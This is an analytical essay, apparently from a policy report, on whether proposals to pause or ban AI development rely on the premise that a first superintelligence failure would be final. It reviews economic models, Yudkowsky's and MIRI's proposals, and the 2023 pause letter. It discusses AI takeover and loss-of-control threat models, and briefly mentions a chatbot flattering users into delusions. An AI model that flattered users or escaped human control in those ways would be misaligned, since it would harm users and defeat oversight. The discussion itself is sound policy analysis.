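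The theorem also requires a much weaker assumption than the one-try premise. A flooded valley is gone for good, but the people who flooded it can regret the decision and treat the next valley differently. In this report's terms, the harm is irreversible but the failure is recoverable. The same is true of a fatal accident involving AI. So someone who rejects the one-try premise can still argue for delay on the grounds that some harm would be permanent.

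### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Several economists have applied these ideas to AI, and they disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the risks of misuse over time. In their model, many sectors of the economy decide when to adopt a new technology that raises productivity but might prove harmful. It is best to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Part of the reason, as Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains, is that it's easier to go back to the old technology before many industries depend on the new one.

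They find, surprisingly, that faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, so that a better technology is also a more dangerous one. None of this requires a disaster that ends humanity. But it supports slower use of AI, and a halt to training would need further argument.

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Joshua Gans (2025) changes the assumption about learning and gets nearly the opposite answer. If people discover harms only by using AI in the real world, delay generally postpones the discovery, so it's better to adopt AI faster, especially if people can reverse its adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives some of his examples, including misinformation, disruption to schools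 and the replacement of workers, all of which are hard to measure in a laboratory.

Gans is persuasive about harms like these, since it would be hard to find out what chatbots do to homework without letting any pupils use one. But his argument relies on people being able to react to what they find, so it doesn't extend to a failure after which nobody can react. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he grants that AI's unintended consequences may well be hard to reverse, and he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. These experiments are partial tries, and someone can support them and still want to stop before the critical try.

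In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow both kinds of learning at once. Their technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. A firm can scale it up but never back down. The firm may care less than the public about the harm, or stand to gain more from success, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. This caps how far the technology may advance in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in. Roughly, the cap stops a reckless firm from going too fast, and the regulator should let a firm go slower than the cap because the firm may have learned something worrying.

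This argument for pacing assumes only that nobody can scale the technology back down. It doesn't determine where the cap should be. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the 2023 pause letter had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Someone could accept their whole theory and still disagree with that judgement, because it depends on what has happened so far and how reliable a guide that is to stronger systems.

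### Two models of when to stop

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a pause near the point where a failure could be final. He defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He studies an 18-month period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at almost every kind of thinking. He adopts the AI Futures Project's judgement that there would be a 75% chance of catastrophe if developers went through this period at full speed.

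Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in the world, which accumulates every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause suspends the second danger but not the first. If development then resumes along the same path, a short pause lowers the risk when

*mA* > *w*.

*A* is all the danger still ahead, *m* is the share of it that a month of research removes, and *w* is the danger the existing model poses in a month. He measures danger on a scale where 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the start of the period, *A* is 1.386, *m* is about 0.086 and *w* is about 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the danger by roughly 0.117. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is dangerous and there is little left for new research to prevent. If research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and every pause increases the danger.

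In his main scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. He also tries a less favourable case, in which half of what people learn from the early models no longer applies by the end, but research on later models is up to three times as productive. Starting the pause in the tenth month then works best, cutting the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the outset. His model is close to a mathematical version of the weak many-tries view. Failure is final and lessons from weaker models carry over, and a year's pause still looks very valuable.

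The value of a pause depends on how quickly research reduces the later danger, which Gan says nobody has measured. He estimates that a month of research removes about 8.3% of that danger, a rate he gets by fitting his model to another AI Futures Project judgement, about how far government limits on risk would help. The invented figures in the table above assume 10% a year. At Gan's rate, a six-month halt would reduce the top row's 50% to about 30%, rather than 47.4%. His model also assumes that the developer obeys the rules and that the danger ends when the period does, and it includes rivals only as a deadline. The 75% is also at the high end, since he cites surveys in which AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%.

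In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom grants that a failed launch would kill everyone and still argues against waiting very long. He counts only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it goes well, because it would cure ageing. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase their expected years of life at any risk of failure *x* below about 97%, the range in which (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

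In his model, when safety improves over time, the best choice is usually to delay launch, mostly by less than ten years. The longest delays are best when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. Never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and safety research hardly helps.

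In the earlier example with invented numbers, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and people who wait face a constant chance of dying that gives them a life expectancy of 40 years. Launching at once gives them 700 expected years. Waiting thirty years gives them about 670, because more than half of them die before the launch. The best delay is a little over nine years, which gives about 910. If the risk starts at 2%, launching at once is best. On Bostrom's values, a thirty-year halt is therefore worse than launching at once, even if the one-try premise is true and nobody has learned anything from partial tries.

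Many people will reject those values. When Bostrom posted the paper for discussion as *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader objected that it assumed away almost every moral and practical problem and that people would quote it as a reason to speed up. He replied that he wouldn't endorse its standpoint all things considered, but thought it worth working out what it implied as one part of a more complex view. Considering future generations makes a large difference, because they would lose everything in a final catastrophe but might lose very little from a delay of some decades. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from their point of view if the delays lowered the risk.

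## The indefinite halt and later bans on superintelligence

Yudkowsky's 2023 article is the hardest case for anyone who thinks a pause can do without the one-try premise. It contains the premise almost word for word and demands more than nearly any other proposal. His argument in TIME comes down to six steps:

1. If the first superhuman AI goes wrong, everyone dies, so nobody learns from the mistake.
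2. A superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would go wrong.
3. Making one safe could take thirty years or more.
4. Nothing that companies or researchers are doing will close the gap any sooner.
5. It makes no difference who builds the AI, or where.
6. So governments must stop the work worldwide, with no exceptions and no end date.

For the second step, Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that facing a hostile superhuman AI would be like the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. For the fourth, he complains that OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out alignment and that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had no plan.

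The third step has the weakest support. Getting from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023 took more than sixty years, and Yudkowsky thinks solving safety could reasonably take at least half as long. But for most of that time researchers had slow computers and little money, so their pace is a poor guide to how long a large effort on safety would take, which might be five years or a hundred.

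Even if Yudkowsky is right that the work would take thirty years, that alone doesn't justify a halt. Aviation took decades to become safe, and people flew the whole time. He needs the first step of his argument to explain why the work must come before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

He also gives a reason to stop that has nothing to do with extinction. Nobody can tell whether an AI system is aware of itself, so a company might create conscious beings by accident and then own them. He thought GPT-4 was probably just imitating talk of self-awareness, but he argued that after another jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, nobody could justifiably say even "probably". Someone could accept this argument and reject all six steps. The argument could support a very long halt, since nobody knows when science will be able to detect consciousness, but a government would hardly risk a war over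 it.

### Airstrikes and the risk of nuclear war

Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country that had not signed a moratorium treaty. This demand, his most notorious, follows from the fifth step, because a treaty that binds only its signatories isn't enough if AI in a single data centre could kill everyone. He also asked governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of such an exchange.

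Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes. In notes on 30 and 31 March, he explained that he meant conventional strikes, even on a country that threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the threat to be explicit well in advance, because he blames both world wars on countries being vague about what they would fight over. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the precedent doesn't cover the hardest case, a strike on a country that could retaliate with them. Yudkowsky admitted that the policy would be extraordinary and did not expect any government to adopt it.

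One critic objected at the time that the plan makes sense for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99%, but is insane for someone who puts it below 20%. A calculation with invented numbers helps to see how far this is right. Suppose a strike would certainly remove the danger from one data centre, but might start a nuclear war that kills two billion people. On average, the strike saves lives if

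*pD* > *qW*,

where *p* is the chance that the data centre causes a disaster, *D* is the number of people the disaster would kill, *q* is the chance that the strike starts a war, and *W* is two billion.

| Deaths if the AI goes wrong | Lowest *p* that justifies a strike, if the risk of war is 1% | The same, if the risk of war is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone) | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 2% | 20% |
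| 10 million | No value is high enough | No value is high enough |

The thresholds in the top row look low because they apply to one data centre, while the critic was talking about the total risk. Suppose 200 such data centres would operate without a ban, each adding the same independent risk. A total risk of 99% then means about 2.3% per data centre, and a total of 20% means about 0.11%. If a ban has stopped all the others and the risk of war is 1%, the pessimist should bomb the last one and the optimist should not, as the critic said.

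The conclusion depends on the numbers. If the risk of war is 10%, even the pessimist should hold back, though by a small margin. If only ten data centres would operate, the optimist's figure rises to about 2.2% per data centre, enough to justify a strike if the risk of war is 1%. People who count future generations would accept a strike at much lower estimates, because extinction would prevent all of those generations from existing and a war with survivors would not. Yudkowsky's ranking of the two dangers makes sense only if some people would survive a nuclear war, since he is comparing a catastrophe that humanity could recover from with one that it couldn't.

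### The article without the premise

On the weak many-tries view, the first step is still true, but people will have learned enough from partial tries to get the critical one right. Yudkowsky's thirty-year estimate then loses its support, because he bases it on the assumptions that people must do nearly all the work before they build anything superhuman and that little of their current work will help. If people learn from each new model much of what they need for the next, a halt of months or a few years before the critical try might be enough.

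A developer who ignored all the lessons could still kill everyone, so other countries would have nearly as much reason to stop that developer as they have on Yudkowsky's view. But they could threaten only the reckless project and leave careful ones alone.

If no single AI failure would be beyond recovery, as the strong view holds, the willingness to risk nuclear war also loses its justification. The worst outcome would then be in the lower rows of the table. Preventing a failure that killed a billion people might still justify a small risk of war, but preventing one that killed ten million could not.

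The premise that humanity gets only one try helps to explain why governments would obey a ban on superintelligence, as well as why anyone would want one. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argued again for a worldwide ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they argue that leaders who expect to die along with their children if anyone builds superintelligence will sincerely keep to a treaty and help enforce it. If an AI failure would be a damaging but survivable accident, a government would have much more reason to cheat, since it might gain a decisive lead over its rivals.

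### Other reasons for an indefinite halt

Someone who gives up the premise might still favour an indefinite halt because nobody would recognise the dangerous threshold in time. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a chimpanzee's brain is much like a human one, only about a quarter of the size. Nobody could have told from the brains alone which species would walk on the moon. AI might cross a similar threshold once it can automate AI research, perhaps quietly, inside one company. This is a good reason to stop early if something terrible lies beyond the threshold. But if people could always step back afterwards, they could find the threshold by crossing it. The difficulty of recognising the threshold therefore affects when a halt should start, but it makes a halt necessary only if the one-try premise holds.

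A second reason is that enforcement takes time to set up and gets harder every month. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* why a halt is still feasible. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes a key machine used to produce the most advanced chips, and a rival supply chain would probably take over a decade to build. Satellites can find the largest data centres because they hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, each of which uses about as much electricity as an average American home. Even a data centre hidden inside a mountain would need power, and running 200,000 chips on diesel generators would take about twenty tanker trucks of fuel a day.

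These advantages will shrink as chips spread and better algorithms do more with fewer of them. That is a strong argument for tracking chips now, and anyone who might someday want to restrict AI can accept it, including people who worry only about cyberattacks. But it does not justify an indefinite halt, because governments can register every large cluster of chips and still let the owners train models.

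Gradual loss of control is a better candidate. Companies and governments might hand AI systems one job after another, because each handover saves money, until people no longer have the skills or power to take the jobs back. Even someone who holds the strong many-tries view can worry about this, since it doesn't require any single failure. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a similar worry from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who said that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

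This could justify stopping for as long as institutions need to adapt, which might be decades. But a company can train a powerful model without using it to replace workers, so the argument supports limits on use more directly than limits on training. To justify a halt on training, supporters of the argument need to show that competition would make limits on use impossible to keep.

Misuse of AI is dangerous whether or not humanity gets only one try. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft for a halt, lists misuse beside uncontrolled AI as a source of global security risks. The usual answer to misuse is to hold back the dangerous capability until there are defences, such as vaccines or repaired software. But some attacks may always be easier than defending against them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*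 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that biological weapons may be an example. A halt on models that make such attacks easy might have to last indefinitely, but it could exempt all other models. Scher and colleagues also think humanity would probably survive the catastrophes that misuse could cause.

The last reason is that the public hasn't consented. In its press release *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute objects that companies are pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent". Unlike the other reasons, this one doesn't depend on any forecast of what AI will do. It can justify a halt of any length, because the public can withhold consent indefinitely. But it is a poor reason to bomb a data centre in another country, whose citizens may well have consented to the technology.

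None of these reasons justifies everything Yudkowsky proposes in his article. Several of them together could make a respectable case for a long halt by treaty, with inspections and sanctions, but not for risking nuclear war.

### The book's way out of a ban

The TIME article named no condition for lifting the halt, but the 2025 book's proposed ban is meant to have one. *Resources for Chapter 13* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time". *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* says that it can't and shouldn't. It argues that somebody would eventually find a much cheaper way to build AI or get around the ban, and that humanity shouldn't stay on one planet at its present level of ability forever.

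They suggest using the time to make people more intelligent with biotechnology. They want future researchers who would never predict that a project will finish on time and within budget unless it will, and who would never commit to a false theory just because everyone around them believed it. Such people might have a chance of getting superintelligence right "on the very first try".

So the premise matters even more to the book than to the article. On the weak many-tries view, ordinary researchers can learn what they need from partial tries and needn't wait for a smarter generation. On the strong view, they can also learn from their worst mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say their plan is meant to overcome scientists' reliance on trial and error, so the plan is unnecessary if trial and error is enough.

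*Will there be warning shots?* argues that AI companies can't learn from accidents the way NASA did after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable cause, silver-plated copper wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. When a chatbot flatters its users into delusions, its developer can't trace the fault in this way and instead retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rarer.

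Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would draw the right conclusion from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the world needed a smarter AI to defend against the next attack. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the riskiest virus research largely continued after Covid, though you would expect even the possibility that Covid came from a laboratory to have led to a ban.

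The comparison with Apollo seems unfair in one respect, because a company that can't explain a fault can still learn that a training method produces it. Engineers used many materials safely long before anyone understood them. But this kind of knowledge is least reliable in new conditions. The argument is therefore some reason to doubt the weak many-tries view, but not to think that people learn almost nothing from partial tries.

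### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. It is the most detailed version of the indefinite halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic:

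- Below 10²² operations, training needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, an international body must approve the training and monitor it.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model at all.

The proposed agreement's ceiling on training compute is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 used, which was more than 10²⁵ operations. Anybody with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), coalition members could take military action against a project to build superintelligence, but only in an emergency or after trying everything else, and they would have to explain publicly why they did. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice.

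The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because limits on computation would otherwise soon become useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be matched with 10²² in a little over four years. Developers could then train a model as capable as one the treaty now forbids without having to report it.

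Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that regulators of other industries act on risks hundreds of times smaller. A 10% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so people can accept this argument even if they think Yudkowsky, who argues from near-certain doom, is far too pessimistic.

But they can't easily accept it on the strong many-tries view. A 10% chance of a recoverable disaster that kills ten million people amounts to a million expected deaths. About as many people die on the world's roads each year, and governments respond by regulating cars rather than banning them.

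The premise is part of the treaty's definitions. Article 1 forbids signatories to develop superintelligence, which Article 2 defines as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". By that definition, building superintelligence is always a critical try. If no AI could ever do this, the treaty's central prohibition would apply to nothing, though its limits on computation would still apply widely.

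Scher and colleagues say their draft treaty must be stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. The nuclear treaty has failed several times, as India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb, and the world survived each failure. Scher and colleagues also cite a treaty banning blinding laser weapons, which shows that states will agree to permanently ban something that could never threaten humanity. A ban with no end date therefore doesn't always need the one-try premise. But few people lost anything from the ban on blinding lasers, whereas many hope superintelligence will cure diseases and make them rich. Giving that up, and making sure no country goes ahead, requires a much stronger reason.

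The length of the halt depends less on the one-try premise than on uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Scher and colleagues admit that a shorter pause, of perhaps five years, might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that could last for decades in case five years isn't enough. They say world leaders could later decide to end it sooner, and on the weak many-tries view, leaders probably should do so.

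Scher and colleagues also say that people who don't worry about misaligned AI might support a halt because of mass unemployment, war or the concentration of power. This is true, but those people should want different conditions for lifting the halt. Someone worried about unemployment, for example, should want it lifted once governments can support people who lose their jobs, even if alignment remains unsolved.

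### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) is the shortest of these proposals and has by far the most support. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public buy-in. More than 70,000 people have signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signers include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and prominent people from both left and right, and are the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

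The sentence contains no argument, and the introduction lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to extinction. Nobody can say which worry persuaded a given signer, so it is better to test the two conditions separately.

The safety condition fits the one-try premise well but doesn't depend on it. Regulators require evidence that a drug is safe before a company may sell it, even though a bad drug kills only some of the people who take it. But they let companies test the drug on volunteers first. Someone who holds the strong many-tries view could propose the same for superintelligence, with small trials first and consensus later. A supporter who insists on consensus before anyone builds it needs either the one-try premise or a reason to think that even a trial would do enormous harm.

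The condition about public buy-in would be just as reasonable if every AI failure were recoverable. Even if superintelligence were perfectly safe, people might refuse it because it would take their jobs, or because they don't want a few companies to make such a decision for everyone.

The requirement of strong public buy-in is also vague, because the Statement does not specify how much support counts as strong or whether people in one country may decide for those in another. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports polling for the Statement in which 64% agreed with it and 5% supported the status quo. This suggests that the public has not bought in yet, but it does not show what would change people's minds.

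The Statement's prohibition is much narrower than what Yudkowsky or MIRI propose. It doesn't mention airstrikes, chips or training runs, and companies could keep improving their models as long as they stopped before superintelligence. That would be dangerous if nobody could tell when a model was close, and a government enforcing the prohibition would have to stop companies much earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would have to stop AI research and development almost entirely. The Statement's wording would therefore lead to something like MIRI's treaty only if nobody can tell where the threshold is and crossing it is irreversible.

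### The proposals in 2026

MIRI's May 2026 summary kept the limits on computation and added a short account of how countries might reach an agreement. The United States and China would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. Later they would warn each other of major training runs before negotiating binding limits. The early stages would be sensible even if every failure were recoverable, so a government could begin them before deciding whether humanity gets only one try.

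Campaigners became more impatient during the year. In September, Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot". The word "another" implies that people have already survived at least one warning. Someone who expects many more survivable warnings could see no harm in waiting, so the appeal is more natural if the next failure might be final. A day later, Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed calls to slow AI down but said the situation required practical solutions. In the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for both an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams.

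A worldwide ban still looked remote. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek reprint of a *Foreign Affairs* article on slowing the AI race, Robert Trager (2026) saw little hope for now that China and the United States would agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He proposed an international body to set AI standards, modelled on the bodies that govern world finance. Such a body could be useful whether or not humanity gets only one try, but it would not halt AI development.

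### Meeting a release condition without building superintelligence

If people can only find out whether something is safe by building it, a ban on building it until they know may never end. The Statement leaves this problem to the scientists who would have to agree that it's safe. They are far from agreeing now. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would turn out extremely badly.

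Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions for lifting a halt, though they leave the details open:

- The field of alignment research has spent years successfully solving problems.
- Experts agree that its methods work for superintelligence.
- There are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems.
- A single, globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

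While the treaty is in force, researchers can work only on fairly weak models, so any years of success will come from those models. Anyone who thinks that lessons from weak models don't transfer to stronger ones should not be reassured by this record, however long it is. If the lessons do transfer, the record is good evidence, but there is less need for such a long halt.

Statistics alone won't solve this. If researchers aligned thirty models in a row without a failure, they could be 95% confident that the chance of failure on the next one was below about 9.5%, barely below the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. Getting it below 1% would take 299 successes in a row. Both calculations assume that the next model is just like the earlier ones, which superintelligence would not be.

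Understanding how models work might offer a way to end the ban. NASA could be fairly confident in a spacecraft that had never flown because it knew the physics, although the loss of Mars Observer shows that such confidence can be misplaced. If researchers could explain a model's behaviour and use that explanation to predict how a stronger model would behave, they might learn a good deal about superintelligence without building it. So it is consistent to doubt that a record of good behaviour will carry over to stronger models but expect that a good theory would. However, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that even a partial understanding of present models would probably let people build much more efficient ones, long before anyone understood the present ones completely. The research that might end the ban could therefore make it harder to enforce.

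Their plan to rely on smarter humans avoids part of the problem, because people could test those humans on tasks unrelated to AI. If a group of researchers had correctly predicted the cost of every bridge and power station for twenty years, their judgement about superintelligence would deserve some weight, but their record wouldn't prove that they were right about something nobody had ever built. The rest of humanity would also have to trust people much cleverer than itself, which is similar to the problem it already has with AI.

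MIRI's treaty allows another way forward. The international body could authorise some specialised training runs and test new models in secure conditions, and the last condition on the list is itself a project to develop AI. So the halt would probably end in stages, with one closely watched project building slightly stronger systems and stopping whenever something looked wrong. This would give people evidence that they cannot get from weak models. But each stage would be either a partial try, which would again leave people relying on transfer, or the critical try itself. No release condition can remove the critical try, so people can only make failure less likely before they take it.

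The public can decide whether it wants superintelligence before anyone builds it. What people want may depend on what the system would be like and who would control it, but voters often have to decide about things that don't exist yet. The Statement's condition of public support therefore doesn't depend on the one-try premise, and it is easier to meet during a halt than the Statement's other condition.

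## The six-month pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked for far less than Yudkowsky did, and it did not claim that humanity gets only one try. Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting outside experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signers first saw the text when they were asked to sign it. According to Fortune (2023), more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March 2023, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By early May there were more than 27,000 signers.

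Nate Soares, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, signed the letter. So did Daron Acemoglu, whose economic argument for adopting AI gradually doesn't involve extinction. The drafters seem to have wanted both kinds of supporter. To support their claim that AI poses profound risks, they cited research on the social harms of language models alongside Bostrom's book on superintelligence and a paper by Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power.

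### The reasons in the letter

The drafters posed their main worries as questions. They asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth, whether they should automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones, and whether they should build nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. They added that unelected technology executives should not decide such things, and that AI companies were racing each other too fast for anyone to plan. Near the end they asked for time for society to adapt, which Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, called the key message.

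Propaganda and job losses cause harm that people survive and can respond to. An election decided by faked recordings is a serious harm even if voters remove the winner four years later. If AI replaces half of a country's office workers, the change will be much harder to handle over two years than over twenty, because schools and welfare systems adapt slowly. This argument for slowing down is equally strong if every mistake is recoverable.

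The objection to unelected executives is about who makes the decision, so it would hold even if the executives chose well. The race between companies makes every other harm more likely, whatever its size, because a company that stops to run more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. The Future of Life Institute suspected that the companies would like to pause and that a public promise by all of them would relieve the pressure to compete.

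Of the letter's worries, only losing control of civilisation comes close to the one-try premise. That could mean a sudden takeover that nobody could reverse, but it could also mean a slow handover of jobs and decisions, and the drafters didn't specify which. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for lawmakers that followed in April, puts the threat to human existence last in a long list that starts with misinformation and discrimination and also includes unstable labour markets and cheap weapons.

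A more awkward problem is that most of these harms come from using AI, whereas the letter was about training it. GPT-4 would have stayed on sale throughout the pause, and people could have kept using it to write propaganda. Supporters of a pause in training therefore have to explain why controlling what companies release isn't enough. One reason is that models can leak. Meta's LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, and Meta still didn't know who was responsible when the policy paper came out. Another is that large models turn out to have abilities their makers didn't expect, so regulators can't prepare for them. Both are decent reasons for a short pause, and neither assumes a failure that nobody could correct.

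### Confidence and reasonable doubt

Two sentences in the letter come closest to the premise. The first says that companies should develop powerful AI systems only once people are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable," which sounds like a demand to get things right the first time. The second says that this confidence should grow with the size of a system's possible effects, so the letter demands less confidence for systems with smaller possible effects.

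Suppose a regulator will accept any system whose expected death toll is below 1,000 (an invented figure). If the worst accident would kill a million people, its chance must be below one in 1,000. If it would kill all eight billion, its chance must be below one in eight million. The rule is the same in both cases, and the one-try premise only helps to show that a system belongs near the stricter limit. Even if no AI failure could be final, a system that could kill a million people would still have to meet the first standard.

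The sentence is also compatible with learning from partial tries. People might become confident about the next model by studying GPT-4, as the weak many-tries view would recommend. The sentence would amount to the one-try premise only if the drafters had said that no experience with weaker systems could justify that confidence, and they didn't.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" says that new safety rules should ensure that systems are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." The phrase comes from criminal law, where a mistake can ruin one person's life. In a footnote, the Future of Life Institute cited as precedent an OECD principle that AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", a milder requirement that is ordinary for consumer products.

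The Future of Life Institute's policy paper uses the same legal phrase for financial advice, although bad advice is not expected to end civilisation. Under its proposal, an adviser who relies on AI would have to demonstrate beyond a reasonable doubt that the system will be as loyal and careful as a human. The institute would also let auditors certify a system with some remaining risk, as long as the developer disclosed the risk and had procedures for limiting the harm. So the high standard of proof seems to be a response to serious harm in general.

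The policy paper does create a different difficulty about the length of the pause. The letter's signers did not make the end of the pause depend on the new rules, but three weeks later the Future of Life Institute described the request as a pause "until they have protocols in place" to make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. That condition could turn a six-month pause into an indefinite halt. If meeting it took ten years, the worries about propaganda and jobs would probably not justify the wait by themselves, and supporters would need to appeal to either the one-try premise or the risk of some very large recoverable harm.

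### What six months could achieve

The Future of Life Institute said its central hope was that the racing companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. In the policy paper it gave governments seven jobs:

- require outside audits of powerful systems;
- make access to large amounts of computing power depend on a risk assessment;
- set up national AI agencies;
- make developers liable for harm;
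- prevent and trace leaks of models;
- pay for more safety research;
- set standards for identifying material made by AI.

The Future of Life Institute estimated that only about 100 people worldwide were working full time on making AI safe, although AI had attracted nearly $100 billion of private investment in 2022. It acknowledged that governments might not finish all seven tasks in six months, but thought a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they laid the foundations.

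| Reason for the pause | Does it need an irretrievable failure? | What six months without larger training runs could do |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and untruth | No | Little, since existing models would stay in use; work on labelling could begin |
| Loss of jobs | No | Little, since schools and welfare systems take years to change |
| Loss of control | Only if it means a sudden, final takeover | Give researchers time to study GPT-4 and design tests for its successors |
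| Decisions by unelected executives | No | Give legislators time to draft laws, though probably not to pass many |
| A race that outruns planning | No | Stop the race while everyone complies, and perhaps produce shared rules |
| Society's need for time to adapt | No | Provide six months of it |

The case for the letter clearly does not depend on the premise that humanity gets only one try. It is arguably stronger on the weak many-tries view, because people need time to learn from each model. The computer scientist Peter Stone gave roughly this reason in a comment that the Future of Life Institute printed in the policy paper. He wanted people to get some experience of how current models are used and misused before anyone rushed to build the next.

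On the strong view, the fear of a final takeover no longer applies, but the other concerns remain. In another comment in the paper, Russell compared AI to nuclear power, where the Chernobyl accident destroyed lives and devastated the industry worldwide. Humanity's recovery from Chernobyl does little to weaken the case for having designed the reactor more carefully.

A pause with a fixed end doesn't quite fit the one-try premise. After six months, companies could have trained models stronger than GPT-4. Someone who thought the next model might be the critical try would want the pause to last until there was good evidence that the new rules were sufficient. A fixed timetable makes more sense if people expect a few more partial tries first.

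Proving that AI failures are recoverable would therefore barely weaken the letter's case. A much stronger objection is that six months would accomplish almost nothing, since the slow changes in the table take years and the fast ones depend on rivals cooperating. The short length did have one advantage. The Future of Life Institute argued that six months wasn't long enough for other countries to catch up, which seems plausible, but it also means that the pause carried little competitive risk partly because it was so short.

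### Yudkowsky's complaint, and a reply

Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter. He respected those who did and thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He estimated that people need thirty years.

The best reply is that a first pause could make later ones possible. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, made this point in its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). He wanted leaders to be able to steer AI development and halt it when it became dangerous, and complained that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". A government can't order the owners of large chip clusters to stop if it doesn't know who they are. Six months might be enough to start a register of them.

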